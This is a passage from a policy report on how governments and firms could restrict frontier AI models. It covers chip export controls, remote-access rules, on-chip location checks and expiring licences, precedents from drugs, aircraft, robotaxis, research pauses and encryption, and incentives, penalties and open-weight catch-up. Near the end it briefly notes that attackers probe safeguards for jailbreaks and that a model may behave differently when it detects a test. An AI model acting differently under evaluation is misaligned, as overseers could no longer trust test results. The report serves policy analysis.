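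National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that, under the rule, a foreign data centre that starts providing this much computing power to a Chinese company needs a licence even if it bought the chips years ago. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. Some Chinese developers could therefore lose computing power they already use.

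Suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre refuses to explain how it checks its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. This gives suppliers a reason to ask, but it leaves much of the investigation to companies that profit from the sale.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed there has never been exported. A Chinese company might therefore be able to rent chips in Virginia that it could not rent in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, could close this gap. It would let Commerce require a licence for remote access to controlled equipment if the department determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The AI OVERWATCH Act also has provisions on remote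 access, but they cover chips in overseas data centres. The White House helped write those provisions, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

### Functions built into chips

A location check could show whether a chip sold to Malaysia had ended up in China. In one method, a trusted server in Singapore sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, and measures how long the answer takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China.

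A location check does not show who is using the chip. A data centre in Malaysia could pass every check while renting all its chips to a Chinese company, so location checks would have to be combined with the limits on remote access.

In 2025, Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-based location tracking their lowest grade for readiness, which is for ideas that lack a working prototype. They gave their highest grade to a simpler method, in which manufacturers and distributors record where they ship chips. That method needs no new technology, but it cannot track chips smuggled onward after delivery.

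Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. But at the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. This weakens the companies' argument, but it doesn't show that tracking would catch a determined smuggler, since software is usually easier to tamper with than a function built into the chip. The Chip Security Act would allow either location tracking or a way of monitoring inventory for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

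Licences that expire would be much more powerful. A chip would work only while it held a valid digital licence, which its owner would have to renew at intervals. An official could then shut down a data centre by refusing the next renewal, even without knowing where it was. With three-month licences, however, a dangerous model could keep running for up to three months. Daily licences would shorten that delay, but the chips would stop working whenever the renewal service failed.

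In 2024, researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, studied built-in controls as a way to exempt some chips from export restrictions. Sellers could ship a chip more freely if it enforced the limits itself. Barnett and colleagues also gave their lowest grade to built-in controls on how people use chips. Even once a reliable version exists, manufacturers would have to build it into new chips and wait for those to replace the old ones.

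### Enforcement in 2026

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it helped supply China with restricted chips. US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List until 23 November 2026, when it also added six other companies. Foreign organisations on the list need special permission to receive US technology.

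The scandal gave new momentum to chip bills that had stalled in Congress for more than a year. It also showed how hard it is to trace chips after delivery, even when investigators suspect a particular buyer.

Licensing can also undo a restriction. Records released in November showed that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If all these chips were as fast as an H100, they could support about 30 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China, so the government still had time to reconsider the approvals.

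The November rule exposed confusion about what the law already prohibited. BIS now says that a rule from October 2023 banned many arrangements for renting chips to Chinese companies. But according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, in May 2025 BIS told exporters only that supplying a data centre that trains models for such companies was a warning sign of possible military or weapons use. If BIS is right about the older rule, a large and visible rental industry broke it for three years. If BIS is wrong, companies that followed the guidance now face penalties for conduct they had reason to think was legal. In either case, it is hard to know how seriously data centre operators will take the new rule.

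### Stockpiles, efficiency and foreign suppliers

Some opponents of chip controls argue that they come too late, because China and others already have large numbers of chips. But a stockpile loses importance as the industry grows. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power will increase tenfold in two years. If so, today's chips would then provide only a tenth of the total. A country that relied on them would fall behind the frontier, but it could still train and run models as capable as today's.

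Better training methods cause a similar problem. Suppose the computing power needed to train an equally good model falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 29,000 chips now would take about 1,070 after three years and about 360 after four, which is less than half the limit in the November rule. The most capable models will probably still need far more chips, so hardware controls could still slow the leading developers while losing their effect on models at today's level.

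To address this problem, Barnett and colleagues discuss banning some research into more efficient methods and tracking key researchers. These measures would be far more intrusive than counting chips and much harder to enforce, because people can share ideas in conversation.

The objection that matters most in Washington is that export controls will help foreign suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

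Those figures show that Chinese production is growing, but export controls may not have caused all of the growth, since China also had its own reasons to want a domestic supply. The figures also don't measure the chips' quality. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) reports that only about 40% of the advanced chips that Chinese factories make with older machines are usable, compared with a normal rate of about 80%. A broker quoted there thinks that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their designs any further with their current tools.

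Controls on those tools also have drawbacks. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and sales there help toolmakers pay for research. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter. One industry veteran expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, a Chinese competitor would take them apart and learn from them. The controls probably slow China for some years, but each new one gives Chinese companies more reason to replace the equipment they can no longer buy.

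Confining a particular model depends mainly on whether a developer can move it to hardware outside US control. Every Huawei chip makes such a move easier, and the second calculation shows that running a model takes only a few of them.

### Surveillance and the off switch

Finding training runs requires information about what people do with their computers. Heim and colleagues try to limit how much is needed by using data that cloud providers already collect for billing and by concentrating on customers who spend tens of millions of dollars or more, so a researcher who rents eight chips would hardly notice. Finding a single running copy of a model would take much closer surveillance, because the activity looks like thousands of others. Barnett and colleagues list monitoring consumer computers as a possible measure, and acknowledge that the measures they describe would greatly expand governments'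 authority over AI.

Another concern is that an off switch could be abused. A government that could disable chips in another country could use the threat in a trade dispute. A hacker who stole the keys for issuing permits could disable chips in thousands of data centres at once. Disabling a chip also cuts off everyone who relies on it, so a hospital might lose its software when the government meant to restrict only an AI developer.

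The June order against Anthropic makes this fear reasonable, although Commerce had only a legal letter, which Anthropic could read and dispute. An expiring permit would let the same officials act without a developer's cooperation, perhaps before anyone had seen their reasons.

Designers could require several independent bodies to approve a chip's shutdown, which would make abuse harder but slow the response to a real emergency. Alternatively, they could build the shutdown function only into large clusters, which would protect small users but mean the function couldn't be used on a single server. Foreign buyers may not trust either design, and those that fear an American off switch can buy from Huawei instead.

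## How other technologies were restricted again

Restrictions on frontier models have a very short history. The government shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, and licences built into chips don't yet exist. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and other technologies have withdrawn access many times, sometimes for years.

A case from another field is a useful precedent if people already had access, something then prompted someone to restrict it, and the restriction could end. The drug, aircraft and robotaxi cases below fit well. The two research pauses fit less well because they mostly stopped experiments that scientists were about to do. Encryption differs from the rest because the US already controlled its export when the software spread. These cases are all famous, so they can show how restrictions work but not how often they succeed.

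### A drug that came back

Natalizumab (Tysabri) treats multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system damages the nerves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in November 2004 based on one year of trial data. The drug cut relapses by about 68% compared with a placebo, according to *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (Temple, 2014), a set of slides by an FDA official.

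On 18 February 2005, the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, told the FDA about cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. The first two patients had taken the drug for more than two years, longer than the trial data behind the approval covered. Biogen suspended sales and all trials ten days after its report. By then about 7,000 people had received at least one dose. Patients received the drug as a monthly infusion and had no supply at home, so stopping deliveries soon stopped treatment.

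Biogen then re-examined its trial patients and found a third case, in someone with Crohn's disease, bringing the total to three in about 3,000 patients. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 3 per 1,000 (the 95% range for a count of three), and it might have risen with longer use. An advisory committee nevertheless voted unanimously in March 2006 to bring the drug back, after hearing from patients who wanted it despite knowing it could kill them.

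Sales resumed that June under a programme called TOUCH. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* explains that only registered prescribers, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it. Patients had a brain scan first, so that doctors could later tell PML from ordinary MS symptoms. They had check-ups after three months, six months, and every six months after that. Biogen and its distributor ran the programme and reported to the FDA.

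The FDA also told doctors not to combine Tysabri with other drugs that affect the immune system, because all three original patients had been taking one. But in 2008, two European patients taking Tysabri alone developed PML, and by September 2013 there were 401 cases. By then, doctors had also learned who was most at risk. Among patients with antibodies to the virus that causes PML, Temple gives a rate below 1 per 1,000 during the first two years of treatment. In the third and fourth years, the rate was 3 per 1,000, or 13 per 1,000 for those who had earlier taken drugs that suppress the immune system.

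The FDA had let the drug return without knowing how dangerous it was, but on terms that helped it find out.

### The legal powers behind a withdrawal

Biogen withdrew Tysabri itself, though the FDA also had powers to restrict it. Tysabri is a biological product, a class that also includes vaccines and blood products, and companies need a licence to sell one in the US. The FDA's *Enforcement Actions (CBER)* says the agency can suspend a licence immediately if there are reasonable grounds for revoking the licence and there is a danger to health. Under the eCFR's *Licenses; reissuance*, the company can regain the licence "upon a showing of compliance", and officials may inspect the company first. Officials must also order a recall of any batch that presents "an imminent or substantial hazard" to public health, according to the U.S. Code Annotated's *Regulation of biological products* (2002).

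Powers over ordinary drugs are weaker. The health secretary can suspend an approval immediately if the drug poses an imminent hazard, but must offer the company a quick hearing and cannot delegate the decision to the FDA (Social Security Administration, *P.L. 75–717*, 1938). *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products* (Burrows, 2010) reports that in 2010 the FDA could not order a recall of ordinary drugs. It had to ask the company to recall them and, if the company refused, turn to seizure or another court action.

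Since 2008 the FDA has also been able to keep a drug on sale under a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) instead of removing it. The U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* (2011) lets officials control who prescribes a drug, where patients receive it and how doctors monitor them, if the drug "would be withdrawn unless" such controls applied. Officials can also impose a REMS on a drug they approved without one if they have new safety information. The company then normally has up to 120 days to propose a plan.

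The law requires officials to explain publicly how each limit on use will reduce the risk, and the limits must not burden patients unduly. The company must assess the strategy within 18 months, within three years and again in the seventh year, and it cannot use the limits to keep a competitor's version off the market. When the FDA approved the first competing version of natalizumab, Tyruko, in August 2023, it put Tyruko under a REMS too, and an FDA letter shows that this REMS was still in force in 2026.

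### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The second crash killed 157 people. Ethiopian Airlines then stopped flying its MAX aircraft, and several other airlines followed, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Grounding*.

China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, on 11 March 2019. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the United States followed a few hours later (Miller and Gillies, 2019, *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes*). By the time the United States acted, the European Union's aviation agency and at least 42 countries had already done so, according to AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX*.

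A day earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had said it had no basis for a grounding. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the FAA changed its position after wreckage showed that the Ethiopian aircraft's configuration just after take-off resembled that of the aircraft in the Indonesian accident. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) also cites newly refined satellite data.

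The FAA waited for evidence that the crashes might share a cause, while other regulators thought two unexplained crashes of a new aircraft were enough reason to ground it. The FAA had certified the aircraft and probably knew it best, yet it was among the last to act. It may have required stronger evidence, or it may have been slow to doubt its own approval. An AI developer that has declared its model safe could also be slow to doubt its own judgment.

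The order covered US airlines everywhere and all other operators in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing, according to Justia's *Federal Aviation Administration March 18, 2019* (2019).

The FAA lifted it in November 2020, after 20 months. Investigators had traced both crashes to software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Fixing the software was only one of the conditions for flying again, which the FAA set out when it approved the return:

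- Boeing had to change the aircraft's design.
- The FAA had to approve each US airline's revised pilot training.
- The FAA itself had to certify every MAX built since the grounding.
- Airlines had to do required maintenance on aircraft they had parked.

Aviation authorities outside the United States reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX independently, and each decided when to allow the aircraft back into the airspace it regulated. An FAA mistake in 2020 would therefore not automatically have returned the MAX to service everywhere.

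### Cruise and recalls by software update

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and trapped her underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles 22 days later.

IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* reports that the DMV gave two reasons for the suspension. It considered the vehicles unsafe for public operation, and it said Cruise had misrepresented safety information, in particular by at first failing to provide the complete video of the collision. Cruise said it had shared the material promptly, but *Cruise Shuts Down Self-Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns* reports that the company halted its robotaxis nationwide even though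 it could have appealed within five days.

The restriction was partial, because Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver. The DMV had imposed an even milder one in August, when it halved the company's permitted fleet after a Cruise car hit a fire engine, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

The California DMV suspended Cruise's robotaxi permits in 2023 with "no set time" for the suspension, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*. Motor Authority's *Cruise parks robotaxis in California after DMV pulls permit* reports that the agency told Cruise what steps it had to take to get the permits back. Cruise never resumed driverless taxi service in the state, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024. Cruise's competitor Waymo continued to operate throughout.

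The same collision also led Cruise to recall 950 cars in November 2023 to change the software that controlled what a car did after a crash. A month later, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and sent most of them new software wirelessly. Owners of cars recalled this way usually don't have to visit a garage or stop driving, and the recall is complete for each car when the update installs.

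An update works when the maker knows what the fault is and the regulator trusts the maker's account of it. The DMV had lost that trust, so a fix for this one kind of crash would not have been enough. The new classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5 resembles a software recall, and the order that had shut the model down resembles a permit suspension.

### Two pauses in biological research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some worried that recombinant DNA might be dangerous. In April 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and seven colleagues drafted an open letter asking scientists to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. *Science* published it that July. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,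 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed".

The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, about seven months after the letter appeared. The roughly 150 scientists there agreed on guidelines that let research resume.

No law enforced the moratorium. It probably worked because few laboratories could do the experiments, the scientists knew each other, and the pause was short. It didn't cover other genetic research or preparations to make money from the discovery, and both continued. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium.

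The second pause was on federal funding for gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen better at causing disease or spreading in order to study how epidemics might start. The U.S. Government (2014) announced the pause on 17 October 2014, and it covered selected research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The announcement followed a series of accidents with anthrax and avian flu at federal laboratories, according to *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* (Steenhuysen, 2017). Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* reports that the pause stopped funding for 21 studies.

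The government could impose the pause quickly and without a new law because it was restricting only its own spending. The pause therefore did not cover research with private or foreign funding, and it also left out work on other pathogens. A laboratory that lost its federal grant could in principle find another funder and do the same experiment, with the same risk of a virus escaping.

The pause lasted just over three years. According to the Congressional Research Service (2022), an agency could fund such research again once it had a suitable review process. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted one in December 2017, which it says lifted the pause on its own research. This condition for ending the pause was easy to check because anyone could see whether HHS had published a review process. Meeting it meant that officials would examine each proposal separately, not that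 any particular experiment was safe. HHS lists only four projects that have gone through the review. Some experts thought the process left important questions open, including how to publish risky results responsibly, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

### Encryption

Until December 1996, the US State Department classified encryption technology as a munition. Exporting it without permission was illegal, and according to MIT CSAIL's *Export controls*, posting it on the internet where people abroad could get it counted as exporting. The Commerce Department then took over but kept restrictions in place.

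The controls depended partly on the length of the key that scrambles a message. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. A machine testing 100 billion keys a second would try them all in about eight days, but it would need 2⁷² times as long for a 128-bit key. By limiting exports to short keys, the government kept foreign users' encryption weak enough for its own codebreakers to break. But faster computers made it possible for everyone else to break the shorter keys too, and a fixed computing threshold for AI has the same weakness.

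Copying was the first obstacle to restricting encryption software again. In 1991 the software developer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a fairly easy-to-use program for encrypting messages, and it spread online. The Justice Department investigated him for three years, according to Reason's *When Encryption Was a Crime*, but never charged him. A conviction might have frightened other programmers, but it would not have removed PGP from anyone's computer.

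The second problem was foreign supply. The mathematics was public, so programmers outside the US could write strong encryption despite US law. American companies risked losing customers to them, and the controls did not make those customers any easier to spy on. The companies and privacy groups lobbied Congress to loosen the controls. In 1998 the government eased the rules for 56-bit products generally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it announced in September 1999 that companies could export keys of any length to most users after a technical review, except in countries it considered sponsors of terrorism. The new rules took effect in January 2000. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes them as the result of a long struggle, which industry regarded as a victory.

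The courts played a limited part. Judges almost never review export decisions, so a would-be exporter usually has to claim a constitutional right (FindLaw, *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy*, 1999). Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish his encryption program, made such a claim and won. The trial judge found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion (Vile, *Bernstein v. United States Department of States*, 2017), and an appeals court also ruled for him in May 1999.

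That court then agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. The case went back to the trial judge, who dismissed Bernstein's remaining claims in 2003 because he lacked standing to sue (Brausch, 2016, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). The litigation put pressure on the government but didn't produce a final ruling against export controls on software. Similarly, after the June 2026 order, Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit once Commerce had lifted the controls.

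The government kept the technical review and the ban on exports to some destinations, but it gave up its main aim of keeping strong encryption out of general use abroad.

### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Authority | Speed | Reach | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tysabri, 2005–2006 | Brain infections in trial patients | The manufacturer; the FDA held the trials and approved the return | 10 days to withdraw; about 15 months to return | One company's drug; later every version sold in the US | FDA approval, with registration and monitoring of all US patients |
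| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–2020 | Two similar crashes | National aviation regulators | US order 3 days after the second crash; lifted after 20 months | Every operator of one aircraft type, country by country | Design changes, approved training, inspections and maintenance |
| Cruise permits, 2023 | A collision and incomplete disclosure | California DMV | 22 days; no end date | One company in one state | Steps the DMV gave to Cruise |
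| Cruise software recall, 2023 | The same collision | The manufacturer, under federal recall rules | About five weeks | 950 cars from one company | The new software is installed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975 | Scientists' concern about possible hazards | The scientists themselves | About a year from first warnings to the letter; over in seven months | All laboratories, voluntarily, for certain experiments | An international conference and agreed guidelines |
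| Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017 | Laboratory accidents and criticism of the research | US government, as funder | Within months of the 2014 accidents; lifted after three years | Federally funded work on three kinds of virus | Each agency adopts a review process |
| Encryption, 1990s | The spread of strong encryption | State Department, then Commerce | Controls already existed; relaxed in stages to 2000 | US exporters; no effect on existing copies or foreign makers | None set in advance |

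### How well the comparison fits AI

Several of these restrictions worked because somebody controlled a physical supply. Biogen could stop delivering an infusion, and aircraft are hard to hide at an airport. A hosted model is even easier to withdraw. But physical control has limits. Burrows cites a 2004 finding by government auditors that most recalled food is never recovered. That hazard eventually disappears because people eat the food or it spoils. Published model weights don't spoil, so an open-weight model is much more like PGP than contaminated food. Governments have a little of the control they lacked over PGP because the model needs powerful chips, but only while it is too large for ordinary computers.

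The FAA, the FDA and the DMV also had the advantage that companies needed their permission to operate, so they could withdraw it and make a company show that it deserved it back. American developers don't need permission to release a model, which is why Commerce resorted to export law in June 2026. A licensing system for hosted models could settle in advance who must prove what, and Amodei's proposal comes close to one. Such a system would do little about people who already have a model's weights.

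The research cases show that restrictions are possible without a licence, but their methods would be hard to repeat for frontier AI. Companies pay for frontier models themselves, so a government can't pause the work by withholding grants. A voluntary moratorium looks more promising because there are only a few frontier developers, as there were only a few laboratories in 1974. But Berg's colleagues gave up some experiments for a few months, whereas AI companies would lose revenue to competitors they don't trust.

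The main thing AI lacks is agreed tests for restoring access. Once investigators had found the MAX's fault, Boeing could change the software and regulators could check the change. With the drug Tysabri, the FDA could count infections per 1,000 patients. For AI, even the industry's scale for rating jailbreaks was still a draft in late 2026, and no published score entitles a developer to restore access to a model. Tysabri suggests that a sensible exit condition is possible even so, because the FDA let the drug return while the risk was still very uncertain and required doctors to register and monitor everyone who took it. A developer could do much the same with a hosted model by admitting known users, recording how they use it and reviewing the results on fixed dates. Mythos 5's return in June was limited to approved organisations, in line with the first of these steps, but the government published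 no schedule for reviewing it. Nobody can monitor the users of an open-weight model in this way.

Even good monitoring would be less reliable for AI than it was for Tysabri. Unlike the virus that causes PML, attackers can study safeguards and look for ways around them. A new jailbreak can make last month's figures useless overnight, while a drug's risk may change slowly as patients take it for longer. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that drug regulators don't have. Evidence that justified lifting a restriction can therefore become outdated quickly, so whoever lifts the restriction needs the power to reimpose it just as fast.

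A long restriction also has a different effect on AI models because developers replace them quickly. The MAX was still worth flying after 20 months, and Tysabri still had few alternatives after 15. By contrast, OpenAI released Astra three months after Anthropic released Fable 5. A developer would probably have replaced a frontier model before a 15-month restriction ended. An order that names only one model gives the developer a reason to abandon it and release a successor, which may have the same fault. The FAA avoided this problem because it grounded a type of aircraft that Boeing could not replace for years. An equivalent AI order would have to cover successors too, as the FRONTIER Act would for models trained substantially on a restricted model's outputs.

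## Which mechanisms can bind competitors

Even an order that covers a model's successors doesn't restrict other companies' models. When California suspended Cruise's permits, Waymo kept operating, and when Commerce shut down Fable 5, GPT-5.5 stayed available. A mechanism's reach is the set of firms and models it can bind. If its reach is too narrow, people who want a dangerous capability can get it from another developer, and the restricted company loses business to that developer.

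The accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 covers more firms than the June order did, but a company that ignores it breaks no law.

### Seven mechanisms ranked by reach

The table runs from the narrowest reach to the widest.

| Mechanism | What it can bind | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's policy | The firm's own models | Every competitor |
| An order to one firm | The models named in the order, and their successors if it covers them | Every competitor, until officials act against it too |
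| An industry agreement | The companies that sign | Companies that refuse to sign or later leave |
| A national statute | Firms in the country above the statute's thresholds | Most foreign developers, and domestic ones below the thresholds |
| Market-access rules | Every firm that sells in the market, wherever it is based | Firms that stay out of the market, and what a firm does elsewhere |
| Supply-chain control | Every developer that needs the controlled chips or machines | Developers with stockpiles or other suppliers, and anyone running a model on a few chips |
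| An international agreement | Developers in all the countries that join | Countries that stay out, and secret violations |

None of these mechanisms can recall copies of a model once its weights are public. An international agreement could at most get many governments to punish people for hosting those copies.

Some of the rankings are debatable. An industry agreement would reach further than a national statute if foreign companies joined it. An order to one firm can also affect others, as OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 showed. According to Fortune (2026), officials had concluded that the model's abilities resembled those that had led them to restrict Anthropic's models. But the effect on OpenAI depended on officials noticing GPT-5.6 and on the company listening to them.

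Market-access rules such as the EU AI Act bind foreign companies that want customers in the regulated market. A developer that earns 30% of its revenue in Europe will probably comply, whereas one that earns 2% there might leave. Either way, the developer can keep selling the same model elsewhere.

State laws are a weaker kind of statute, and even their sponsors doubt they are enough. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers to work together. They considered coordinated efforts to pace development "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe.

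### A model with two firms

A simple example shows why a firm may not want to restrict access to its models if its competitors don't. Firms A and B each decide whether to restrict access. The numbers are hypothetical scores for how well each firm does, with A's first.

| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not restrict** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

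If B restricts, A scores 3 by restricting and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A scores 0 by restricting and 1 by continuing. Whatever B does, A scores 1 point more by continuing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and score 1, although both would score 3 if they both restricted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the leading developers.

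Now suppose a regulator penalises any firm that doesn't restrict. With a penalty of 2, the scores become:

| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A does not restrict** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Restricting is now better for A whatever B does, because 3 is more than 2 and 0 is more than −1. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, since a firm gains 1 by continuing. The firms also have to expect to pay it, so if the regulator catches only half of violations, the penalty has to be more than 2.

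Suppose instead that the penalty of 2 applies only to A. A restricts, but B still does better by continuing, so A scores 0 and B scores 4. A is worse off than with no penalty, and customers can still get the capability from B. A larger penalty for A wouldn't help, because it still wouldn't apply to B.

### When firms might restrict anyway

The model assumes that a firm always gains by continuing, which may be wrong. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. If restricting earns a firm trust worth more than 1, that benefit has the same effect as the penalty and makes restricting the better choice.

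Anthropic's sales offer weak support for this. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, citing the company's amended share prospectus, reports that revenue rose 47%, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, despite the June shutdown and the summer's pauses. It adds that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This suggests that a company can survive a short restriction. It doesn't show that restraint attracted customers, since most of the pauses affected only training and demand was already growing quickly.

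Firms may also care about safety itself. Suppose each firm thinks that racing ahead alone would be dangerous, so it values this outcome at 2 instead of 4. If B restricts, A now prefers to restrict too (3 against 2). If B continues, A still prefers to continue (1 against 0). Each firm will then restrict without a penalty if it has good reason to believe that the other will. Independent evaluators inside both firms could provide that reason, as long as each firm trusts the other's evaluators.

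Repeated decisions can also help firms keep an agreement. Suppose the firms face the same choice with every new generation of models, and each permanently stops restricting access if the other breaks the agreement. A firm that cheats gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If it values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses are worth 2*d* ÷ (1 − *d*). These losses exceed the gain when *d* is more than one third, so the firm doesn't need to care very much about the future to keep the agreement.

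However, each firm has to notice when the other cheats, and outsiders have trouble telling whether a training run has stopped. A firm might also expect a permanent lead from AI that builds its own successors, and would then have little reason to care about later rounds.

### Penalties against revenue

A penalty deters a company only if it exceeds what the company would lose by obeying. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to about $184 million a day, which makes many existing and proposed penalties look small.

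| Maximum penalty | Amount | Compared with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, per violation | $1 million | About 8 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation | $2 million a day | 1% |
| FRONTIER Act, per violation | $10 million a day | 5% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, emergency provisions | $20 million a day | 11% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of 2025 revenue | $138 million | About 18 hours |
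| EU AI Act, 3% of estimated 2026 revenue | $1.5 billion | About 8 days |

The EU bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, which favours a company growing this fast. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.59 billion. The 2026 estimate is the $33.24 billion in revenue from the first nine months plus a fourth quarter equal to the third.

Suppose an emergency order under the Kill Switch Act removed a model that brought in 30% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $55 million a day. Based on revenue alone, paying $20 million a day would be cheaper than obeying. The actual loss would probably be smaller than the lost revenue, because some customers would switch to Anthropic's older models and the company would save the cost of running the new one. Lost profit is therefore the better measure, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that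 quarter.

Some of Anthropic's costs would continue during a restriction, though. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and needs revenue to pay for that, so a long restriction would be much harder to bear than a short one.

Criminal penalties also give companies a reason to obey. In his June letter, Lutnick threatened criminal as well as civil penalties, and Anthropic shut its models down within hours. The FRONTIER Act would allow prison sentences for wilful violations. Growth makes a fixed fine less important to a company but doesn't shorten a prison sentence. A daily fine could keep up with growth if lawmakers set it as a percentage of recent revenue.

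### How long until an open-weight model catches up

A penalty has little effect on a developer whose model is already on thousands of other people's computers. The effect of a restriction therefore depends partly on how soon an open-weight model can do what the restricted system can do.

In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old, and Axios reported in July 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap.

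A developer might restrict a hosted model for six months, starting three months after its release. If open-weight models lag hosted ones by four months, an equally capable open-weight model appears one month into the restriction, and anyone can use it for the remaining five. The restriction then denies people the capability for only about one month.

| Open-weight lag | How long the six-month restriction denies the capability |
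|---|---|
| 3 months | Not at all |
| 4 months | 1 month |
| 8 months | 5 months |
| 9 months or more | All 6 months |

With a four-month lag, extending the restriction would achieve nothing, but starting it on the day of release would deny the capability for four months instead of one. This is a strong reason to test models before release.

The estimate can be wrong in either direction, because an average lag may not apply to a particular skill. Anthropic's tests in June showed that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could already find the same software flaws as Fable 5, so the lag for that skill was zero. For long attacks that an agent carries out alone, the lag might be much longer than four months. Another company's hosted model could also match the restricted one sooner than any open-weight model does.

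A restriction may itself lengthen the time open-weight models take to catch up. If developers of open-weight models train on a hosted model's answers, cutting off those answers will slow them down. These developers may also decide not to publish a dangerous model's weights, as DeepSeek's new policy allows.

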